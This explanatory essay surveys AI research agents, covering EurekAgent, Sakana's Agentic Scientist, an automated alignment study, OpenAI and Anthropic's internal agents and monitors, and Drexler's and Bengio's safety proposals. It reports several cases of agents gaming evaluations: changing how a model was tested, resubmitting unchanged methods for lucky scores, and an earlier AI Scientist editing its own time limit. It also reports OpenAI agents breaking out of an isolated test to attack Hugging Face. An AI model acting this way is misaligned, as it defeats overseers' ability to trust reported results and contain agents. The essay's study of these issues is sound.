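EurekAgent's circle packing cost less than $11 in model fees. It beat the earlier AI record by 0.000013, and the scoring program lets circles overlap by up to a millionth of a unit. Enlarging all 26 radii by half a millionth would also add 0.000013 to the score. The earlier record used the same tolerance, so the comparison is fair by the rules, but it's unclear from the score alone whether EurekAgent found a better arrangement or just used more of the tolerance.

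The graphics routine, which is about 4% faster, is a more useful gain. The contest it came from had closed, so the team retimed the leading entries on its own processor. The lead in machine learning is one medal, based on a single run of each contest.

Bounded agents can evidently set records cheaply when a program can score every attempt. The experiments don't include a run without the limits, so they don't show whether the limits made the results worse. They also leave out problems without a score, such as those Du and Chung gave their agents. *EurekAgent* leaves people to choose valuable directions and devise the metrics.

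### Contracts and checks in The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that checks more than the score. A central program, the meta-controller, manages several agents that share a fixed number of research cycles. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a contract with a plan, a list of checks and a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. This agent may not run experiments, so a different agent carries out the plan.

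The contract is complete when an attempt passes every check, even if the score is poor. Unlike EurekAgent, which ranks its attempts only by score, this system can therefore count a well-run test of a bad idea as finished work. A new program still replaces the agent's current best only if it works correctly and scores higher. Later stages remove parts of the winning program one at a time to see which of them mattered, then draft a paper and compare its claims with the data.

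Sakana's agents share their conclusions after every cycle. In one test, sharing sped up progress but did not significantly change the final scores, so there is no strong reason to prefer it to EurekAgent's approach of keeping agents separate within each round.

Lange and colleagues also used an early version as an assistant on a real paper. They chose the topic, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. They set checks that a high score couldn't override, including a ban on using backpropagation's calculations in disguise. The agents then worked out how to extend the technique from two categories to many.

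People corrected the draft before submitting it. They changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" a rival to say that the two perform about equally well, and they removed citations that didn't support the text. They added words equal to 17.5% of the draft's length. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper, although one of its three reviewers leaned towards rejection. No outside experts have reviewed the other papers from this system.

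The checks failed in a different project, where agents had to improve the training of a model that solves maths problems. In two of three runs with one type of agent, the agent also changed how the model was tested, letting it answer several times and submit the most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. The instructions did not require the test to stay the same, so none of the checks covered this change, and people found it only when they inspected the programs by hand.

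Another type of agent had the opposite problem: it followed the instructions so strictly that it never readjusted the program's settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results. Lange and colleagues also recall that Sakana's first AI Scientist edited its own code to extend its time limit. A limit doesn't constrain an agent that can rewrite it, which is a good reason to keep the clock and the scoring program out of the agent's reach.

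### Ten failures with tests attached

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, often lacks a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten failures, such as deception, flattery of the user and invented facts, for which tests already existed. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model to reduce it. They had up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

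For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. With two tests, for example, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while closing half of each gives 0.5. A method that leaves any test unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't score well by improving only on an easy test.

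Before training, each agent had to write a short paper on its method, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the results. The paper served the same purpose as a drug trial's written plan. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test data.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a further test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods and because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky.

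The cost difference is still large. Five agents working for 48 hours at roughly $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model fees. A single idea from a person paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours could cost $1,200.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they seem to need little advice about method once people have chosen the failure and the tests. The choice of tests still mattered, because agents that optimized for only one test found methods that didn't carry over to others.

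Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the confirmed cheats became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study also comes partly from Anthropic, whose own model did both the research and the monitoring.

The results apply only to failures that somebody can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. On such tasks, agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A time limit doesn't help, since an agent can make such an error well before the deadline.

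### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, though nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

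By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. This doesn't show that the agents achieved three times as much as the people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and agents taking on bounded pieces of the work.

OpenAI also writes that people "still set our research priorities", decide which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale, pause or release a system. As evidence, it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weak support, because an agent may choose a research direction in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to pursue it.

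People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. But an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figure doesn't show how many would have failed without intervention.

Anthropic published a different measure eleven days later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. Full autonomy would include identifying the problem and deploying the solution without human involvement.

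According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each type of task, and separate copies of Claude rated the level of automation. If Claude overestimates its own part in the work, the copies that rated automation may overestimate it too.

In May, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that a survey of how people used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's size and framing. The new index relies on work records, which should help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

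In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, too many for people to watch most of what they did. An automatic monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in a month with a billion decisions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and around 50 of those reached a person. Staff also see the results of the tasks they assign, so human oversight isn't limited to those 50 transcripts.

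### Why the limits may loosen

Human review is expensive compared with the work it checks. At the rates Chen and colleagues paid, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 37 hours of an agent's. It is also slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If agents make a share f of a project s times as fast, the whole project becomes

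1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose review takes 20% of a project and agents do the other 80% ten times as fast. The project speeds up by a factor of about 3.6, and review now takes 71% of the remaining time. Infinitely fast agents would raise the factor only to 5. After that, the company can go faster only by reviewing faster or reviewing less.

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles roughly every four months, and expects tasks that take a person weeks to be possible in 2027 if this continues. A supervisor who looks only at finished work would then review it less often and have more to understand each time. Reviewing work at milestones within the task would solve part of this problem, but each review would add to the time reviewers spend.

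Some recent systems also move decisions from people to agents. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists normally choose which hypothesis to pursue, but an "autonomous" mode lets the system choose. *Sage-Taiyi* (2026) decides whether to continue, redirect or stop a line of research, as a programme director does at ARPA-E. *ScientistTwo* (2026) looks for weaknesses in the best existing method and generates ideas for fixing them, although a person still supplies the scientific problem.

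OpenAI wants to go further and build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" with systems that work indefinitely. Such a lab could run indefinitely without an unbounded goal, because people could keep giving it new bounded tasks, and OpenAI describes the 2028 system as working under human supervision. So far, competition seems to be pushing companies towards systems that work for longer with fewer interruptions.

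Companies can also tighten the limits. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and restricted the rest. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

But limiting one project can shift work to others. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving work to other models.

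## AI agents given research questions with no measure of progress

Without a scoring program like EurekAgent's, an agent has to judge for itself whether it is making progress. Du and Chung describe two ways its judgment can go wrong. The agent may value different things than scientists in the field do, or it may drift towards easier questions and then justify them as important. They call this drift the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

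### Six agents and three withheld answers

In October 2026 Du and Chung reported testing AI agents on research questions with no measure of progress in Station, a simulated research community. Three of its six agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents chose their own directions, asked a coding assistant to run experiments, wrote papers for an internal archive and sent each other messages. Each run lasted 300 steps, and each agent took one turn per step. An ordinary agent had to leave after at most 150 steps, but a successor could inherit its notes and continue the research.

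Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop agents from abandoning hard questions. In the first, one agent becomes the Supervisor and gives up its own experiments. The other agents must send it research proposals and stick to them for at least 60 steps. The Supervisor may not suggest topics and is instructed to refuse almost every early request to change course. In the second, each agent must review its own work from a human expert's viewpoint every 50 steps.

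The questions came from three papers that ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, had selected for oral presentation. The agents received each question and the software to investigate it, but not the paper's findings or internet access. Before the runs, Du and Chung split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. Afterwards, they counted how many of these parts appeared, with evidence, in Station's final reports.

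Two other systems tried the same questions. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 has a lead agent that delegates work to others, while Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 has a central program that searches a branching tree of experiments. Du and Chung ran AI Scientist-v2 on three different models, so its results are given as ranges across the three.

| Question | Parts | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
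|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program that learned a box-pushing game by trial and error make plans? | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs follow a few simple patterns? | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How does a recurrent network, which processes inputs in sequence, remember them? | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station did best on findings that come early in an investigation. In the box-pushing task, it recovered 99% of the findings about where the program represents its future moves, but only about 60% of those about what happens when someone alters these representations. It also missed that the program plans both forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. In the language-model task, it recovered every finding that simple patterns exist, but only 18.5% of those about using the patterns to predict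 or generate text.

The recurrent-network task produced a clear case of the streetlight effect. The original paper explained how such networks remember and forget, but Station's agents often tried to improve a network's memory instead, a goal that let them measure their progress.

### How much the scores can bear

Du and Chung gave the other systems at least as much time for experiments as Station used on average, but did not match the amount of text the agents produced. On the box-pushing question, Station wrote 7.5 to 9.0 million tokens (pieces of words) per run, about twice as many as Codex Multiagent-v2. The extra text doesn't explain Station's lead. After 100 steps, Station's average score was already 61.2%, and on two of the three questions it had written about as much as Codex did in total. On the recurrent-network question, AI Scientist-v2 wrote at least four times as much as Station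 and did far worse. Combining models from three companies may have helped Station, since each rival run relied on one.

GPT-5.5 graded all the reports. In the box-pushing paper, one author checked this grading by scoring six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with GPT-5.5's majority verdict on 64 of 66 judgments. That is reassuring, but the check covered only one question, and four of the six reports came from the weaker systems, for which "not found" is usually the right answer and probably an easy one.

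Some of the models may have seen the answers in training, since their training data ended between January 2025 and January 2026 and the box-pushing paper came out in April 2025. Du and Chung reply that the models recovered few of the findings when asked directly, and that a report earned credit only if it included experimental evidence. But a partly remembered answer could still help an agent choose the right experiment. Someone named Stephen Chung also co-wrote the box-pushing paper, so whoever framed that question may have known its answer well.

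People also did much of the hardest work by choosing the questions. Each question was known to lead to about ten findings good enough for a leading conference, and scientists starting a project don't have that assurance. An author of the box-pushing paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's findings and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concerned minor details.

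Station's agents also worked on two questions without a source paper. One was about "subliminal learning", in which a language model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on unrelated number sequences from another model. The agents found a setting in which the trait did not transfer, then restored the transfer by adjusting only the model's early layers. Du and Chung repeated the test with five animals, and it worked for all five. They believe this result is new.

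The other question was how to stop models from misdescribing images. Agents found that halving the output of part of a model's last two layers raised its correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tried this on 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, although another model gained 12.7. When agents choose their own methods, their final results still need to be tested on new examples.

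### When the original researchers marked the work

To avoid leaked answers, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a new kind of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, graphics processors and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

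The agents did all the engineering without help, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours still left, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work, a conclusion that one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

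AI reviewers told the agents about many of the same faults. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea, and repeated most of the other mistakes.

This evidence also has weaknesses. It covers two questions, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to write up a negative result. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon achieve runaway self-improvement. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company limits that model's abilities in AI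 research.

The two sets of results are compatible. A report can contain 60% of a paper's findings and still be unpublishable, because Station's score counts findings individually, while conference reviewers accept or reject the whole argument. Both studies also found that the agents were poor at judging which directions were worth pursuing.

### Reasons to think the problem is deeper

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models and better software around them won't fix such failures, and gives four reasons.

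1. AI methods need numbers to optimize and plenty of data, so scientists who use them drift towards problems that offer both.
2. Journals leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work, so models can't learn it from published papers.
3. Training a model to give answers that people prefer pushes it towards the consensus.
4. Most scientific benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, and current systems rarely use physical experiments to correct the models behind their predictions.

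The argument concerns natural science. Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomous discovery is easier in mathematics, thanks to proof checkers.

In a test of the claim about consensus, 12 models proposed hypotheses that would extend about 100 published papers. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained an estimated 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 when ten models each proposed one. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Asking more models therefore adds little variety, but the comparison doesn't show whether ten scientists who had read the same paper would differ more. Nor does it show that preference training caused the similarity, since the models also learned from much of the same literature.

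The lack of knowledge about failures looks easier to fix. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists. Laboratories could record more of their failures, and Bisht and colleagues propose a public register of every hypothesis an AI system tests.

They conclude that today's systems are useful partners to scientists but can't replace them. The best-known "AI scientists" fit this description fairly well.

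- **AI Scientist-v2** produced three papers that its developers submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. In Du and Chung's tests, people supplied its research questions and experimental materials.
- **Co-Scientist**, from Google, has agents propose rival hypotheses, rank them in a tournament and improve the winners. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, counts it among the systems that work under expert oversight, and says people's role with such systems can shrink to setting the objective, writing prompts and supervising.
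- **Robin**, from the research organization FutureHouse, proposed a drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages eyesight. According to Bisht and colleagues, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.
- **Kosmos** searches the literature and analyses data, using a shared record to keep some 200 agent runs consistent. Bisht and colleagues report that people supplied the same three things as for Robin.

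The workshop result is also weak evidence of research ability. Kirgis and colleagues point to experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

### Many ideas in a smaller area

Agents could still help science by proposing far more ideas than people can. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas that AI models generated under five prompting methods, including versions of AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. Each idea started from five related papers. Tang and Yang used a program to represent the meaning of every idea and paper as a list of numbers, then measured the distances between these lists.

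| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were more similar to each other and closer to their starting point, even though the models were told to produce novel ideas. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

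The second and third comparisons are less clear-cut than the first. Both use later papers that cite at least one starting paper, and scientists sometimes cite a paper in passing when writing about a quite different subject, which would make human research look more adventurous than it is. Covering next year's common topics is also an odd test of originality, because a very unusual idea would fail it. Agent Laboratory, which tells its agents to be unlike anything seen before, moved furthest from the starting papers and covered fewer of the common topics than a single plain prompt.

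*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) found a similar pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than the others and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

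Most of these papers predate AI agents and used older machine learning methods. Only 0.75% of all the papers studied used AI, so the difference can't have narrowed science as a whole by much. Some clustering is also natural when a method works only where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and it fits the first of Bisht and colleagues' reasons.

A tool can also widen the range of topics researchers study. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that after AlphaFold predicted the previously unknown structures of some proteins, basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structures scientists already knew. Early drug development had not yet increased. AlphaFold made these neglected proteins easier to study, but people still chose the topics.

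If agents favour familiar ideas, removing their time limit could just produce more of them. Rewarding unusual ideas, as novelty search does, might help more, though people would then have to discard the ones that are strange but not useful.

### Would longer and freer runs find more?

Station's questions had no measure of progress, but its runs still ended on schedule, and its results were better with more structure. When Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and the regular self-reviews, the score on the box-pushing question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and agents stayed with a line of research for an average of 55.5 steps instead of 67.0. They tested only this question and removed both mechanisms together, so either one might account for most of the difference.

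Structure doesn't always help this much. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the choice of AI model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the software around it explained 1.5%. Kirgis and colleagues also told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but another AI agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Station's Supervisor was instructed to refuse, which may be why its rule worked better.

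A defender of open-ended agents can reply that all these runs were too short and too restricted. Station mostly missed findings that build on earlier ones, which take time to reach, and the papers took human researchers months of work. The Supervisor seems to have helped by making agents persist, so perhaps they should persist for much longer. A checklist of known findings also can't measure new discoveries, which a freer agent might make.

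Existing evidence gives this reply little support. Extending Station's runs from 100 to 300 steps raised its average only from 61.2% to 62.7%, well within the variation between runs. Kirgis and colleagues extended their five-day deadline by 24 hours, and neither agent's paper became acceptable. They suspect that several more weeks wouldn't have helped either, because the agents hadn't used all the time and money they already had. But a model with better judgment might use a long run well, and nobody has tried runs lasting months.

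A fair test would give every group of agents the same model, the same unpublished questions and the same total budget. One group would work in a single run of 3,000 steps. Another would work in ten runs of 300, with people reading the results after each run and deciding what to continue. The test would use separate groups to compare whether agents may change the question, and whether they are told to answer it and stop or to keep discovering as much as they can. Specialists who didn't know which group had produced a report would then judge everything in it, including discoveries outside any checklist.

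The test would need many more than Station's three runs per question. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, roughly what Station's results suggest, researchers would need about 16 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. If the longer runs did better, that would be a reason to run agents for longer, but those runs could still have an end date. The results would support open-ended agents only if agents told to keep discovering outperformed agents told to answer the question and stop, on the same budget.

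## Two proposals for AI science without open-ended agents

We can't learn from agents with poor research judgment how to organize research once AI systems do it better than people. Two proposals address that situation. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would divide research among many AI services with limited tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, would build a system that explains the world and answers questions about it but has no goals of its own.

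### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of AI services could do everything people might want from a superhuman agent. Each service does one kind of task, with limits on its results, resources and time. One of his main examples is a translation system, which takes in a text, returns another, and then finishes. Knowing more history, chemistry and psychology could improve its translations without giving it any reason to do something else.

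The collection can cover any task because making a new service is also a task. If no existing service can do a job, a development service can build, test and deliver one that can. Better services help build the next ones, so AI research can speed up without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks tasks with limits on time and resources don't naturally give a system reasons to seek power.

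Drexler applies this to an imagined agent that is told to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps test subjects to do it. He finds it hard to see why developers would treat medical research as one task for one system. Developing even one treatment takes many separate skills, and managers have to compare competing proposals. He also counts oversight by regulators, doctors and patients as part of the task, since the law requires much of it.

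A search for an Alzheimer's cure might include tasks like these.

| Task | What the service delivers | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Compare theories | The evidence for and against 20 possible causes | After two days of computing |
| Propose experiments | Ten plans with their costs and risks | After the tenth plan |
| Analyse brain images | A count of protein clumps in each of 5,000 images | After the last image |
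| Build a better image analyser | A program that finds 95% of the clumps in test images | At 95%, or after spending $20,000 |
| Criticize a planned trial | A list of flaws and dangers | After one day |

People would use the results to decide which theory to pursue and whether to begin a trial. They would work toward the open-ended goal, and no service would need to do so.

Drexler expects people to keep making these decisions. He accepts that AI will control actions that need very fast responses, such as missile defence, but strategic choices usually allow more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, though it could still steer people by how it describes them. Drexler would therefore have advisers that predict the results of each option and are not optimized to win acceptance. He concedes that competition may favour advice that people find appealing.

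### Whether services can match a single agent

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that services can be both safe and competitive, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. He gives his own essay as an example of work that doesn't divide easily. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression kept changing. Explaining Alzheimer's could also be hard to divide, since a scientist who looks at the brain images herself may notice something that a table of clump counts leaves out.

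Ngo thinks the "overseer" service that combines the other services would need broad knowledge and might have to carry out plans over very long periods. If the overseer had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer's job into bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how much this would reduce performance.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people who can't improve on the AI's advice, and perhaps to give the whole system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

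In a LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah expects services to come first but thinks a single agent would do better at most tasks once someone can build it. He reasons that neural networks trained on a whole task have tended to beat systems assembled from human-designed parts, for instance in computer vision.

Developments since 2019 support part of this view. One general language model can now translate, write software and plan laboratory work, jobs that used to need separate systems. But developers can combine many abilities in one model without giving it one lasting aim, and they often use such a model in the way Drexler describes. EurekAgent, for example, runs the same model in separate sessions, each with its own task and deadline. Drexler adapted his proposal to language models in a 2023 post, "The Open Agency Model", in which some models propose plans, others criticize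 them, and people choose among them.

In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which a bounded service writes a plan to cure cancer. The service stops when it delivers the plan, but the plan could involve deceiving people or even killing everyone. Someone in a hurry might pass it straight to machines that carry it out. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would then be in the plan, where they should be easier to spot and fix, but he admitted that he couldn't really say why. A deadline for writing the plan doesn't limit its contents, so people would still have to review it before anyone carried it out.

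Drexler also acknowledges that advanced services could help someone build the kind of agent he wants to avoid. He hopes strong AI security services will be in place by then. Dai doubts there will be time to set them up, because someone could assemble an agent as soon as the services needed to build it exist.

### Gwern's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen gave more general reasons to expect agents in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only informs or advises people. He argues that agents will be worth more than tools, because waiting for people to act is slow. He also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, calculations and experiments can learn faster than one that relies on what people give it.

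The advantage of choosing data can be very large. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a compound among 1,000 possible doses. It knows that the highest dose works and that every dose above the lowest effective one also works, and its tests are never wrong. If it has to choose all its tests in advance, it needs 999 to be sure of the answer. A system that sees each result before choosing the next dose can halve the remaining range each time and needs at most ten tests.

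The example supports Gwern's point about learning, but the search still ends after ten tests. Self-driving laboratories also choose their own experiments within limits. His argument is therefore a good reason to let a system choose its actions, but it gives much less support for a goal with no upper limit.

How much human review slows research depends on how long each experiment takes. The yeast in the Chalmers laboratory grew for 20 hours, so an hour of review would make each experiment 5% longer. The same review would make a five-minute software experiment take 13 times as long. Gwern's point about speed is therefore much stronger for AI research than for most biology.

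Drexler proposes letting basic AI research run quickly while people guide and monitor it from outside, and placing tighter controls on systems that act in the world. The July attack on Hugging Face makes that division look less secure, because OpenAI's agents reached an outside company from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

### How Scientist AI would answer questions

Drexler's proposal still allows many small agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that isn't an agent. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act, each of which comes in degrees. Their system would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

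It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model favours theories that predict the data well and take few bits of information to describe:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits).

The inference machine then averages the predictions of all the theories, giving the more probable ones more weight:

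P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose two theories of Alzheimer's fit the data equally well, but theory A is two bits shorter than theory B. A is then four times as probable as B, so their weights are 80% and 20%. If a new drug has a 1% chance of causing dangerous brain swelling under A and a 30% chance under B, the inference machine outputs a risk of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, whereas a system that used only A would output 1%.

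There are far too many theories to calculate the average exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they favour have so far been tried only on short theories in particular fields.

### Proposing an experiment without wanting a result

The same probabilities can help people design experiments. A standard method is to choose the experiment that should reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. Statisticians measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂p, and the expected information from an experiment is

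H before the result − average H after the result.

With theories A and B at 80% and 20%, two possible experiments compare as follows.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if A is right | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a positive result if B is right | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of A after a positive result | 96% | 80% |
| Probability of A after a negative result | 64% | 80% |
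| Expected information | 0.13 bits | 0 bits |

Experiment 2 is more likely to give a positive result, but its result wouldn't show which theory is right. The method picks experiment 1 because the theories predict different results for it, whereas an agent rewarded for positive results would pick experiment 2.

A critic can object that choosing experiments is already a form of agency. The method favours gaining more knowledge, whether the results are positive or negative. Without a limit, that preference could lead to the same power-seeking as the pursuit of novelty or a cure.

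Bengio's team would keep this preference out of the system that makes predictions. Separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searching and using tools, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded. For example, a short program could request an estimate of how much information each of 50 experiments would yield, sort the list and stop, and people could then choose from it. Zitnik describes a similar arrangement for biomedical research, in which scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it.

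This is a good answer for a program that sorts a list, but a program that planned and ran a year of experiments would be an agent in the ordinary sense, even if it got all its predictions from a system with no goals.

### Keeping goals out during training

A system might also acquire goals by accident during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two safeguards. The training data would separate "this person claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system tries to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would also never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. Results from an experiment the system suggested could still go into the training data for a later version, as ordinary observations.

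They then prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group possible systems by performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in 10,000.

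Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. They expect C to be small because training gives no reward for such coordination. This is plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system, and the formula offers little reassurance until someone can estimate both. They also list requirements for a method of separating claims from facts, but don't supply a finished one.

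The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. That is a large gap for medicine, where even an honest system could rate a dangerous drug as safe because nobody had tested the drug on the patients it harms.

### Wrapping it in an agent, and losing the race

People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain that a program could keep asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer and report back what happened. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high. This could stop an ordinary customer, but someone with full control of the software could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and international treaties.

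Scientist AI might also be slower than agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect it to answer quickly, because the neural network would do most of its calculation during training. They also think it could learn from less real data by training on examples that its world model generates. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way by playing games against itself. But people already knew the rules of Go, whereas Scientist AI would have to work out the rules of biology from data before it could generate reliable examples.

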